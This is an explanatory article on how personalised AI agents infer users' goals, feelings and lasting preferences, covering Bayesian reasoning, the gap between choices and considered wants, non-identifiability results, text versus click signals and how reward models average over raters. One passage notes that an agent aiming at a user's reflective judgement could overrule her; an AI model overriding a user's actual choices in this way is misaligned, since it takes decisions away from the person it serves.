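# Inferring users' intent, sentiment and preferences in personalised AI agents

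## What intent, sentiment and preference mean for an AI agent

A personalised AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for a particular person, such as searching for flights, booking a table or answering email, and adapts its actions to that person. Users rarely explain why they want something, mention that the last result annoyed them, or list their habits. Researchers call these unobserved reasons, feelings and habits latent, meaning that an agent can only infer them from what it does observe.

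Intent is a person's goal in the current task. Sentiment is how the person feels about something, such as the agent's last action, and covers satisfaction, frustration and mood. A preference is a lasting tendency to favour some outcomes over others across tasks.

### From language model to agent

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers build it in stages. In pre-training, they run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. The model can then continue almost any document, but this is a different skill from helping someone. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

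Instruction tuning deals with that. It is a kind of fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, that uses requests paired with good responses. Developers usually then collect judgements about which of two answers is better and train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. They release the result as an off-the-shelf model, which can follow instructions but has had no extra training for inferring what a particular user wants.

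Developers turn the model into an agent by running it inside another program. That program gives the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as a flight search, a calendar and a mailbox. The model writes a tool call, the program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there until the task is finished. To give the agent memory, the program stores notes about the user separately and copies the relevant ones into the text the model reads, because the model's weights usually stay fixed between conversations.

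Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey of the field, write this loop as a policy, π(a | s, h). It gives the probability of each action a, given the state s of the outside world (the user's messages, the search results) and the agent's internal state h (retrieved notes, reasoning so far). Personalisation adds one term:

π(a | s, h, p)

Here p stands for the user's preferences, which can lead the agent to act differently on the same request from different people. The agent doesn't know p, so it has to estimate p from the data it has gathered about the user. In the survey's scheme, the user's feedback on the outcome then refines that estimate.

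The estimate is part of a user model, which is whatever an agent holds about one person and uses to predict or serve them. A user model can be a list of notes, but *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) assumes no particular form for it, and separates the whole store from the portion that a system assembles for a given request. For example, a system might draw on the same store for a budget when booking a hotel and a tone of voice when writing an email.

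### One trip, three kinds of inference

A hypothetical traveller, Ruth, is using an agent to arrange a trip from Boston to Lisbon. She books a nonstop flight for $900, although a flight with one stop costs $600. She opens a hotel's page and leaves after forty seconds without booking. The agent then drafts an email to the person she is meeting in Lisbon, and she cuts the draft from three paragraphs to two sentences before sending it.

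Ruth's intent might be to arrive rested on Thursday morning, her sentiment might be irritation at a wordy draft, and her preferences might include nonstop flights and short emails. An agent needs to keep these apart because they last for different lengths of time. The intent ends with the trip and the irritation may be gone by lunch, while a preference ought to carry over to later trips. If the agent records a one-off goal, such as arriving rested, as a preference, it will buy Ruth expensive flights all year, and if it treats a preference as a one-off goal, she will have to repeat herself every time.

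Xu and colleagues similarly divide the data into historical data, which exists before the task begins and captures who the user is, and interaction data, which arrives during the task and bears on what the agent should do now. Sentiment is also momentary, but it needs its own category because a pleased user and an exasperated one can have the same goal. The survey also divides preferences by subject. Behavioural preferences concern how a person communicates and reasons, and are often stable across tasks, like Ruth's preference for short emails. Topical preferences concern particular things and interests, and vary more with context, like her preferences about flights. The label "behavioural" is a little misleading, since the user may have stated such a preference outright.

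Some experimental evidence supports treating preference and intent as separate. *Act2Intention* (2026) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, on which models infer what a phone user intends from actions on the screen. The paper tests several models with and without a persona, a description of the user that includes preferences. With the persona, every model got better at predicting the category of the user's next intention. The persona helped mainly at this general level, for instance by indicating that the user likes to open shopping apps, and much less with details such as which item the user wanted. Similarly, knowing that Ruth likes nonstop flights helps an agent choose among flights to Lisbon but doesn't help it predict that she is going there.

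Some researchers want a personal agent to do more than match its user's tastes. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) requires the agent to decide as its user would. A defining property is that the agent can anticipate the user's intended action without an instruction at every step. This requirement covers intent as well as preference, and it assumes that the user's reasons can be inferred from instructions, past interactions and context.

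### Statements and signals

An agent learns some things from explicit statements, such as "I only fly nonstop", a star rating or a correction. It learns the rest from implicit signals, which are behaviour that the person did not mean as a message to the agent, such as a purchase, an edit, a pause or an abandoned page. All three of Ruth's acts are implicit signals. She shortened the email herself, for example, instead of telling the agent to do it, which would have been explicit.

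The line between explicit and implicit preferences is less clear in practice, because a statement can be explicit about one matter and only a clue about another. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an account of how ChatGPT's memory works, lists three forms that a preference can take: an instruction about responses ("don't bring up Stan again"), a personal constraint ("I'm vegetarian") and an implicit preference. Its example of an implicit preference is a user who mentions living near San Francisco and should therefore get local suggestions. The user stated where they live, but ChatGPT has to infer that they want local suggestions.

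Xu and colleagues observe that explicit signals are often highly informative but scarce, so developers turn to implicit signals. These are plentiful, but each can be interpreted in several ways. The table gives some examples for Ruth.

| What Ruth did | An intent | A sentiment | A preference | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booked the $900 nonstop | A meeting starts two hours after she lands | She is still sore about a connection she missed last week | She pays to avoid stops on any trip | Her employer is paying |
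| Left the hotel page | She only wanted to see which district it was in | The price annoyed her | She avoids large hotels | Her phone rang |
| Cut the email | The recipient had asked only for an arrival time | The draft's gushing tone irritated her | She writes briefly to everyone | The draft had the wrong dates in it |

Several entries in a row can be true together, and further observation will separate some of them and leave others tied.

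### Weighing the explanations

Probability theory has a standard way to handle this. The prior is the probability given to an explanation before seeing a piece of evidence. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence if the explanation were true. The posterior is the probability of the explanation once the evidence is in. Bayes' rule connects them, with H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

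P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses about Ruth's flight. Under the first she has a lasting preference for nonstop flights and pays extra for them on nearly every trip. Under the second she has no such preference, and pays extra only when something about a particular trip calls for it. Say the prior for the first is 30%, leaving 70% for the second. Say also that a person of the first kind would book the $900 nonstop 90% of the time, and a person of the second kind 30% of the time. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

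In a hypothetical group of 100 travellers like Ruth, 30 have the preference, and 27 of them book the nonstop. Of the other 70, 21 book it anyway. So 27 of the 48 people who book it have the preference, which makes the posterior 27/48, or about 56%. The booking nearly doubles the probability of a lasting preference from 30%, but the result is still not far from even.

Suppose the agent also sees in Ruth's calendar that she has a meeting two hours after the nonstop lands. Almost anyone would take that flight, so we might put the likelihoods at 95% for people with the preference and 85% for people without it. If both kinds of traveller are equally likely to have such meetings, the posterior is 28.5/88, or about 32%, barely above the prior. Ruth's choice is the same as in the first calculation, but it is weaker evidence here because people without the preference are almost as likely to make it.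 The ratio of the likelihoods has fallen from three to one to nearly one to one.

The hard part of using Bayes' rule is supplying the priors and likelihoods. A prior can come from Ruth's own history, which Xu and colleagues describe as a "front-loaded prior", or from people in general when she has no history. Likelihoods require some account of how people with a given goal or taste behave. An explanation that nobody put on the list gets no probability, however well it would have fitted. Nobody programs off-the-shelf models to do this calculation, so Bayes' rule serves mainly as a standard for judging their guesses.

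### The assistants of late 2026

Several companies now offer the public assistants that remember users, act unprompted, or do both. Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that remembers details a person mentioned only once, makes suggestions unprompted, keeps working after the person closes the app, and checks before it sends an email or buys anything. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set one up within about six weeks, according to company figures reported in Shao's *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet* (2026). On 29 September, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that make progress between conversations and, since late October, text some US subscribers with updates unprompted (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Duet on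 21 October (*Release notes*, 2026). Shao writes that Duet checks connected email and calendars, drafts replies and follows up unfinished work without waiting for a prompt. It also draws on memories that users have already built up in Claude, where Anthropic leaves memory on by default for individual plans. Google's Gemini Spark takes on longer tasks that a user delegates, according to Sharma's July article, *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access* (2026). Google merged Spark into the main Gemini chat in October, and by 18 November it offered free access to an agent that shops, calls businesses and manages a user's day, according to Bonggolto's *Google just made its best Gemini agent free* (2026).

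What these systems store has also changed. OpenAI's first version of memory, in April 2024, saved notes during a conversation and relied on strong cues such as an instruction to remember something. Since April 2025, a background process has also drawn on past chats, and the 2026 version updates its entries over time, for example by changing a planned trip to a past one. The resulting profile includes guesses. In *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, Caswell points out that users can quickly spot and delete a wrong fact they once stated, whereas a wrong assumption affects every later answer and is the hardest kind of error to see. She adds that OpenAI acknowledges the summary page may not show the whole profile.

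### Where the limit may lie

A user who types a request states at least part of their intent, but an assistant that acts before being asked has no request to go on. Companies are attracted to such assistants because users don't have to ask. Simo, in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, presented Pulse, an earlier OpenAI feature, as help for people who do not think to ask or do not know how. Siegler (2026), in *The AI Assistant Wars*, thinks that proactive assistants may succeed because they spare users the blank page. This benefit depends on the assistant guessing well, so it is worth testing the claim that inferring what a user means, feels and prefers now limits personalisation more than storing facts or carrying out tasks does.

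The claim seems plausible, since assistants on the market already keep years of notes and can fill in forms and pay at a checkout. Their ability to infer what users want seems less consistent. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that models could generally uncover a user's hidden preferences through conversation, but their success varied a great deal with the task. The experiment used 2025 models and simulated users, each played by a program with preferences fixed in advance.

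There is evidence, however, that storage, usage quotas and permission rules also limit agents. OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's memory in 2026 because stored information was going stale or turning out wrong, and because the old system scaled poorly to hundreds of millions of users. Part of that problem is inference, since an agent can work out that Ruth has left Lisbon from today's date, without any new fact about her. Shao reports that Duet checks accounts every few hours because continual checking would use up a subscriber's quota much faster. Even an agent that correctly guesses what a user wants must wait if its maker requires permission before a purchase, as Meta does.

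One way to test whether poor inference is causing Ruth's agent to choose the wrong hotels is to give it an accurate written description of what she wants from this trip, how she feels about the results so far and what she usually likes, while leaving its memory and tools unchanged. If it then picks a hotel she is happy with, poor inference was the problem. If it still picks the wrong one, better guesses about Ruth would not have helped.

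## Deciding what to infer and whether behaviour can reveal it

Anyone describing what Ruth wants must first choose among three targets: what she will do, what she wants, and what she would want if she thought it over with the facts in front of her. These often coincide. But suppose her only appointment in Lisbon is a dinner on Thursday evening, and she books the $900 nonstop without noticing that it lands at five in the morning, ten hours before her hotel room is ready. An agent that aims to predict her behaviour is right if it predicts the nonstop. But she wanted to be rested for dinner, and if she had noticed the arrival time, she would have taken the $600 one-stop flight, which lands mid-afternoon.

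The target determines what counts as a mistake, so a developer has to settle it before choosing data or a method.

### What people do and what they would choose

Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, write the gap between behaviour and considered choice as an equation. D(X) is the decision a person makes in circumstances X. D*(X) is the decision the same person would make with all the information they could feasibly have had, a full understanding of the situation and careful thought. The error is the difference between them:

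ε(X) = D(X) − D*(X)

Established approaches make different assumptions about the gap between what people choose and what they want. Economists who rely on revealed preference treat choices as a direct record of what people want, so they assume the gap is close to zero. Policymakers who "nudge", for instance by enrolling workers in a pension plan unless they opt out, assume that nearly everyone errs in the same direction, in this case by saving too little. Designers of recommender systems assume that errors average out to zero once the system has accounted for the features of the person and the choice.

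An agent that learns Ruth's tastes from her bookings assumes, as a recommender does, that her choices reflect her preferences. If she occasionally picks a bad flight at random, her mistakes will roughly cancel out over many trips. But if she overlooks arrival times on every trip, the same mistake will accumulate, and the agent will learn to book flights that land in Lisbon at dawn.

Errors of this kind can be common. In one set of New York City data that Ludwig and colleagues discuss, 47% of people who received a court summons for a low-level offence failed to appear. When researchers redesigned the summons form to put the time and place near the top, failures to appear fell by 7 percentage points, so at least some of the absentees had not understood the original form. Inferring what they wanted from their behaviour would have led to the mistaken conclusion that they preferred to skip court.

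Ludwig and colleagues want algorithms to aim at D*, which they call reflective equilibrium, a term from the philosopher John Rawls. An agent with this aim could overrule Ruth in the name of a judgement she has never made. As a check, Ludwig and colleagues suggest giving a small random sample of users extra information and suggestions to see who changes their mind. People already at reflective equilibrium should change less. This would catch Ruth's dawn arrival, although a user may also stick to a choice because they never read the new information.

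A first-time buyer may not yet have a settled preference for an agent to infer. *Beyond expert users* (2026) models a shopper who starts with opinions about only some of the features that will matter and forms more in response to what the agent does. The shopper then picks an item from the agent's report, and the pair succeeds only if the pick is the right one. The agent can therefore include the right item and still fail, because the shopper hasn't yet formed the opinions needed to tell it from similar items. The model fixes the right item in advance, but real preferences may be less orderly, as the paper concedes, and people sometimes revise settled views.

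### The inversion problem

Even when a person has a definite preference, behaviour reflects it indirectly. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) compares inferring mental states from behaviour to using sonar. A submarine's instruments measure how long a sound takes to return, and the commander needs physics to infer from that time what is in the water, because the speed of sound depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. The paper defines an inversion problem as any task whose goal involves a mental state that the behavioural data do not measure directly. Solving one requires a psychological account of how the mental state produces the behaviour, which is then used to work backwards from the behaviour to the mental state.

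Their main illustration is an imaginary "smart pantry" that records what its owner eats and restocks itself to match. The milk never runs out, and the owner likes some of the unfamiliar foods it orders. But the owner has a weakness for Doritos, and has kept it in check by buying only a few small bags. Because those bags are soon empty, the pantry orders larger ones, and then more of those, and the owner ends up eating far more than they want to. The pantry has correctly predicted what its owner will eat, which is different from what its owner likes on balance. Choosing small bags was behaviour too, and more deliberate than finishing an open bag, but the pantry loses that evidence when it takes over the shopping.

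The paper's real example is an audit of Facebook by Ludwig, Mullainathan and two colleagues. It compared two ranking algorithms. The feed orders posts by how likely the user is to engage with them, and People You May Know suggests new friends by how likely the user is to connect with them. In the United States, the feed ranked posts by Black friends lower for white users, and posts by white friends lower for Black users. In India it ranked posts by Muslim friends much lower for Hindu users. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for how interested users were in the content. When asked, users valued posts from both groups about equally. People You May Know did not show the same bias.

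Kleinberg and Mullainathan attribute the difference to automatic behaviour. People scroll through a feed quickly and without much thought, which makes them more prone to in-group bias, whereas they choose friends more deliberately. Adding a friend is also behaviour, yet it did not show the bias. This counts against the objection that people tell researchers what sounds fair but reveal their real preferences when they scroll. The comparison between the two algorithms doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because a feed and a list of suggested friends differ in other ways too. However, in a laboratory study where people used a simplified recommender, bias seemed to increase when researchers put them under time pressure.

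Facebook had plenty of data on its users. Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue that more data of the same kind may help predict behaviour better without making inferences about mental states any clearer.

### One habit, three explanations

A simple model of noisy choice shows why. Let A be eating the crisps and B leaving them in the cupboard:

P(choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b·d + h)))

Here d is how much more the person values A than B, which we can measure in dollars, and b is how consistently their choices follow that value. When b is 0, value has no influence on their choice, and as b grows they choose the option they value more almost every time. Habit, h, is a pull towards A that has nothing to do with its value, for example because the bag is already open on the counter. When b·d + h is zero, the person chooses A half the time, and the probability of choosing A rises towards 100% as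 that sum increases.

Suppose Ruth owns a smart pantry and eats crisps on 88% of evenings. The sum is then 2, because 1/(1 + exp(−2)) is 0.88. But many combinations of b, d and h give a sum of 2. Ruth may like crisps a lot and choose a little erratically (b = 1, d = 2, h = 0). She may like them only slightly and choose very consistently (b = 4, d = 0.5, h = 0). Or she may prefer not to eat them but do so out of habit (b = 1, d = −1, h = 3), in which case she is a dollar worse off, by her own valuation, each evening she eats them.

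Watching Ruth for longer wouldn't show which explanation is right, because all three put the sum at exactly 2. After 100 evenings, a statistician could say with 95% confidence that the sum lies between about 1.4 and 2.6, and after 10,000 evenings, or 27 years, the range would narrow to between 1.94 and 2.06. A pantry using any of the three explanations would predict her evenings equally well. But the right shopping depends on which one is true, because another bag is a small treat if Ruth likes crisps and a small harm if she eats them from habit.

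Developers often break the tie without noticing. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to learn from people's judgements about which of two answers is better, is the same formula with b fixed at 1 and h at 0. It would assign all three versions of Ruth a value of $2 for crisps. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) finds that models of this type rest on hidden assumptions about strength of preference that do not match real data. Asking people how much better one answer was than the other measured strength of preference more accurately. The paper also proves that training on only the order of people's preferences cannot reliably select the model they would like best, because the order does not show whether a large gain on one request outweighs a small loss on another.

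### Changing the setting

The explanations do make different predictions if something in Ruth's kitchen changes. Suppose the pantry moves the crisps to a high shelf, and this removes the habit (h = 0) but doesn't change her tastes. Or suppose it charges her a dollar each time she eats them, which lowers d by 1. The table gives the share of evenings on which each explanation predicts she will eat them after each change.

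| Explanation | As things are | High shelf | One-dollar charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes them a good deal (b = 1, d = 2, h = 0) | 88% | 88% | 73% |
| Likes them slightly, chooses consistently (b = 4, d = 0.5, h = 0) | 88% | 88% | 12% |
| Eats them from habit (b = 1, d = −1, h = 3) | 88% | 27% | 73% |

The shelf reveals the habit but doesn't distinguish a slight liking from a strong one, while the charge identifies the slight liking but doesn't distinguish a strong liking from a habit. We need both changes to distinguish all three, and we would learn more from a few weeks of each than from 27 years of ordinary evenings.

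This works only because we assumed what each change does. Suppose Ruth's rate drops to 27% once the crisps are on the high shelf. We would conclude that she had been eating them from habit, but she may instead like crisps and hate climbing on a stool. If avoiding the climb is worth $3 to her, d falls from 2 to −1 and the formula also gives 27%, so her behaviour so far can't show which explanation is right.

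### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They split a person into two parts. A reward function R states how much the person values each outcome, and a planner p turns that reward function into behaviour, with whatever biases and blunders the person has. The result is a policy π, a full account of what the person would do in every situation:

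p(R) = π

An observer sees at most π and has to recover both p and R, but many different pairs produce the same π. In one, the planner is perfectly rational and the person values doing exactly what they do, so no action is a mistake. In another, the planner ignores the reward function, and the person acts as they do without wanting anything. In a third, the person always pursues the opposite of what they value. The crisps formula allows this third case too, because b = −1 and d = −2 also multiply to 2, which describes someone who dislikes crisps and reliably chooses what they dislike.

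Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual scientific preference for the simplest explanation that fits does not rule out these candidates, which most people would reject as absurd. Each absurd pair can be specified with little more than a description of π itself, so it is about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be. The sensible account, in which a person has particular tastes and failings, is probably more complicated because it must also specify which actions are failings, so a preference for simplicity would tend to favour the wrong answer.

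The theorem holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so no experiment in Ruth's kitchen can get around it. But it doesn't make the inference hopeless. People work out what their friends want all the time, by assuming that a friend isn't pursuing the opposite of what they value and that regret usually signals a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions like these, which they call normative, and cannot get them from the behaviour itself. Someone building an agent therefore has to decide which assumptions are safe enough to use.

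Kleinberg and Mullainathan would take psychology's accounts of why behaviour departs from preferences and write them as explicit mathematics. Economists have done this for impatience. Someone may prefer $5 today to $10 tomorrow, yet prefer $10 next Sunday to $5 the day before. A model that gives extra weight to the present explains both choices, and economists can estimate that weight from data. Search engine designers have dealt with a similar problem, since people click on results near the top of the page even when better ones lie further down. Eye-tracking studies measured this effect, so designers could correct for it when they used clicks to judge quality. Neither correction recovers everything about what a person wants, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan don't think it needs to. An automated pantry would already be better if it restocked fruit as usual but treated eating Doritos as ambiguous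 evidence of what the person wants.

They also recommend comparing several behaviours that differ in how automatic they are. A click takes little thought, while reading an article to the end or commenting on it takes more. If Ruth clicks on celebrity news all day but never finishes an article, the clicks are probably a poor guide to what she wants. But even the most deliberate behaviour on record may still be partly automatic. Estimating what she would do with no automatic reactions at all means extending the trend beyond the data, and how far to extend it depends on an assumption about its shape.

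### When people explain themselves

Ruth could also say, "I wish I didn't eat these." That remark would do more to settle the matter than any number of bags she eats. Statements also help when options differ in several ways at once, as most do. The $900 flight was nonstop, but it may also have left later or been with an airline she likes. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a method that uses a person's choices between pairs of options to infer which factors seem to matter most to them, then puts the top three into plain language. The person then affirms or removes each one.

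However, a statement is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to it too. To learn from what Ruth says, an agent has to assume something about when her words match her wants. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models judge this, using records of 42 people playing a repeated game against five AI agents. In each round the player and the agent could talk, and then each chose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each earned 2 points. If only one defected, the defector earned 3 and the other earned nothing. Players therefore had a reason to promise cooperation and then defect. In the rounds used for prediction, 96% of the decisions players announced were to cooperate, and players broke 28% of those promises.

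Eight open-weight models then predicted each player's decision. A model's score was how often it gave a higher probability of cooperation to a round in which the player cooperated than to one in which the player defected, with 50% being chance. The models scored 80% with only the record of earlier decisions, 70% with only the dialogue, and 79% with both, so adding the dialogue to the record did not detectably improve the score. It did change which rounds the models got wrong. When the models could read the current round's dialogue, their accuracy rose from 76% to 95% on promises that players kept and fell from 65% to 17% on promises they broke. The models gave too much weight to what players said. When players announced a decision they had not yet made in that game, they followed through 40% of the time, while the models predicted 69%.

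Ruth has less reason to bluff her own agent than these players had to bluff an opponent, so the 28% probably overstates the problem for a personal assistant. The models were also fairly small and ran with reasoning switched off. But people also break promises to themselves. If Ruth's agent has already seen her announce twice that she is giving up crisps, it should give the third announcement less weight.

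People can be better than recommender systems at forecasting their own enjoyment. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses data from MovieLens, a film-rating site that asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. It compares these forecasts with predictions from the site's own recommender and from several that the researchers trained, most of which used collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's ratings from those of people with similar histories. The paper treats a rating as the sum of four parts: the film's general appeal, how generously the member tends to rate, the match between the member and the film, and random variation on the occasion. A recommender with millions of ratings can estimate the film's appeal and the member's generosity very well, but the member may know more about the match, for example that the trailer didn't interest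 them.

Members' forecasts had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings they later gave, compared with 0.34 for the site's recommender and 0.54 to 0.59 for the trained ones. Adding the member's forecast to all the information available to the recommenders cut the squared error of prediction by 26%. But on old films with many ratings, the recommenders did as well as the member or better. Members correctly predicted which of two films they would later rate higher 72% of the time, compared with 64% to 67% for the trained recommenders, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Only 551 of the 26,020 forecasts led to a usable later rating, and people mostly rate films they have chosen to watch, so the sample leans towards films that members expected to like. Members also ignored nearly 99% of the site's requests for a forecast, which is a drawback of asking.

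### Words against clicks

People describe their general tastes in reviews, profiles and conversation. *Large Language Model Driven Recommendation (2024)* sets out the usual trade-off between this kind of language and behavioural data. Purchases, views and clicks are plentiful and come in a fixed format that is easy to train on, but they give a narrow picture of the person. Language is harder to process but can express far more. For example, "I loved the hotel but would never stay there with children" contains a preference, a condition and a hint about the guest's family, while a five-star rating gives only a score.

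*Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) compared the two more directly. It represented users in three ways: as a table of the items each had interacted with, as free-form text describing their preferences, and as a short list of features that a language model extracted from that text. For users with little history, predictions from text were substantially better than those from collaborative filtering, and they remained competitive as histories grew. The short list kept most of the text's predictive value, which is useful for an agent because Ruth could read and correct such a list.

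The finding for new users fits earlier work. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) found that a language model given a written description of someone's tastes could compete with methods based on item ratings when there were few ratings. The claim that text also competes when histories are longer is newer, and not every result supports it. In *Using Language Models for Music Recommendations with Natural-Language Profiles*, Gagliano, Homan and colleagues found written profiles less accurate than matrix factorisation, a standard form of collaborative filtering. A likely reason is that a language model wrote the profiles from people's listening habits, so they could only summarise behaviour that matrix factorisation already had in full. Text that users write themselves can include facts that are missing from records of their behaviour.

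Clicks capture tastes that people might never think to mention. *GenZ* (2025) looked for describable features of films that would explain the patterns collaborative filtering finds in Netflix ratings. A language model that didn't draw on those patterns proposed genre, theme, pacing and plot structure, much as a person might if asked what they like. The features that explained the ratings instead included particular actors and composers, specific awards, franchises and narrow ranges of release dates. One was the composer John Williams, whose films belong to several genres but appeal to some of the same people. Few of those viewers would call themselves fans of films he scored, so an agent that relied on their descriptions would miss this preference.

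Reviews also leave out most of what people do. *A Technique to Model Product Information and User Reviews (MPIUR)* (2026), which combines reviews with other product data, discards purchases and ratings that have no written review. The paper acknowledges that this may bias the data towards people who write reviews often. A system that collects reviews may also fail to use the opinions in them. MPIUR's ranking step treats every interaction as a positive example, so a one-star review counts as much in a product's favour as a five-star one.

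Ruth has never reviewed a hotel, so a model trained only on reviews would have no information about her, despite her years of bookings and shortened emails. Cruz and colleagues got their best results by combining all three representations, so there is little reason for her agent to rely on one alone. The gain is only in prediction, though. An agent could use everything Ruth has written and clicked to predict her crisp purchases perfectly and still order too many.

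## Why off-the-shelf models guess the typical user

Before Ruth's agent has read any of her emails or bookings, its guesses about what she will like come from training. An off-the-shelf model learns about people in general during training, but not about Ruth, so it starts by treating her as a typical user. This does little harm if she is one, or if the model changes its guess quickly once it has evidence about her.

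### Averaging over writers

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in documents written by a vast number of people. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, points out that these documents contain no direct evidence of their writers' states of mind. Novels and advice columns do explain why people act, but only when someone thought the reason worth writing down, so they rarely cover small actions such as closing a hotel's page after forty seconds.

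Andreas argues that a model can still work out something about an author from the text so far, because this helps it predict what comes next. If authors fall into types, the probability of the next word w after a context c is a weighted average over the types t:

P(w | c) = Σ P(t | c) × P(w | t, c)

The weight P(t | c) is the probability that an author of type t wrote context c. When the context contains no evidence of the author's type, each weight is that type's share of the training text.

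In an invented population, 70% of people who write emails are chatty and open with a pleasantry 90% of the time, while the other 30% are brisk and do so 10% of the time. For a stranger's email, an ideal predictor would give a pleasantry a probability of 66%. If it always wrote the likelier opening, everyone would get a pleasantry, including the brisk people. Now suppose the context includes two old emails from a user named Ruth, and neither opens with a pleasantry. The probability that she is brisk rises from 30% to 97%, and the probability that her next email opens with a pleasantry falls to 12%. So a model trained on everyone's writing can still write like Ruth if it has some evidence about her and uses it.

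Small experiments suggest that models learn to identify types of author. Andreas trained a simple language model on 10,000 artificial encyclopedia articles. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. The articles carried no label for author type, but halfway through an article, Andreas could identify the type from the model's internal activity with 98% accuracy. Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment in which a model trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, without their star ratings, developed a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. That unit could classify film reviews as positive or negative with 92% accuracy.

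These coarse distinctions show in almost every sentence an author writes. Personality is subtler, and older models often fell back on the average when inferring it. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral a person's Facebook posts and asked them to fill in a 60-question personality questionnaire as that person. The posts did not consistently make the answers more accurate than answers given without them, and adding more posts did not reliably help. The models were more accurate for people near the middle of each scale. For people with very high or very low scores, their answers often stayed close to the centre, or were accurate at one end of the scale and inaccurate at the other. Facebook posts may reveal little about some traits, but GPT-4 did better when the researchers gave it the person's trait scores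 directly, especially for extraversion and neuroticism.

Average accuracy can hide a model's failure to tell users apart. Most people would rather have a free upgrade than a delay, so a model that gives the popular answer to every question will agree with most people most of the time. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) therefore used a stricter measure. It tested models that had detailed data about real people and answered questions as those people would. For each question, it measured whether the model gave higher answers for the people who had given higher answers themselves. The correlation was only 0.08 when the model had no description of the person. Detailed data raised it, but it was still no stronger than the correlation between height and intelligence.

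### Averaging over raters

People's judgements of answers, collected after pre-training, add a second average. Developers typically use these judgements to train a reward model, which scores each answer, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The reward model's input includes the request and the answers but usually not who judged them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this missing information hidden context. The term covers anything that affects a judgement but is absent from the reward model's input, such as the rater's income or the day of the week.

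A reward model trained in the standard way, with the Bradley–Terry formula, provably ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer. Suppose 45% of users prefer short answers to medium ones and medium ones to long ones, and the other 55% have the opposite order. The table shows how often each length wins.

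| Answer | Against short | Against medium | Against long | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | | 45% | 45% | 0.45 |
| Medium | 55% | | 45% | 0.50 |
| Long | 55% | 55% | | 0.55 |

(The paper's own formula also counts each answer against itself as half a win, which moves the scores closer together but leaves the order unchanged.)

Suppose 55% of users prefer long answers and 45% prefer short ones. A language model trained to get the highest score from a reward model based on all their ratings will write long answers for everyone, so 45% of users will get their last choice. Collecting more ratings from the same population wouldn't help, because it would only measure that split more precisely. Telling the reward model which group each rater belongs to would help, because it could then rank long answers first for one group and short answers first for the other.

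The Borda count also ignores how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose the first group would rate the short, medium and long answers 10, 8 and 0 out of 10, while the second would rate them 6, 9 and 10. The medium answer then has the highest average rating (8.55) and the long answer the lowest (5.5). The reward model still puts the long answer first, because it learns only from how people rank the answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Poorer students then miss information they may need to afford college, while the majority is spared only a little reading.

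The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally likely to come up. It concerns information that the reward model lacks, but a request can supply some of that information. Someone who begins with "quick question" probably wants a short answer, and a reward model can learn that. The model then averages over the people who would write that request, who are more alike than users in general but not all like Ruth.

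A developer can at least find out where raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested these on a dataset in which half the judgements were about which answer was more helpful and half about which was less harmful, without labelling which were which. In one version, the text of the answers accounted for 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% when all the judgements were about helpfulness and 77% when all were about harm. The drop showed that something unrecorded was affecting the judgements. A developer who saw a wide range of scores for long answers would similarly learn that users disagree about length, but not which length Ruth prefers.

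Raters can also only choose among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about which answers they preferred to everyday requests, and compared their choices with what 21 language models wrote. It scored both on two dimensions of values, secular versus traditional and self-expression versus economic and physical security. People in every country varied widely, while the models' English answers clustered in one corner and matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model independently wrote four answers to the same request, on average only 15% of the sets contained one that leaned towards traditional values, so a rater who wanted such an answer usually couldn't choose one.

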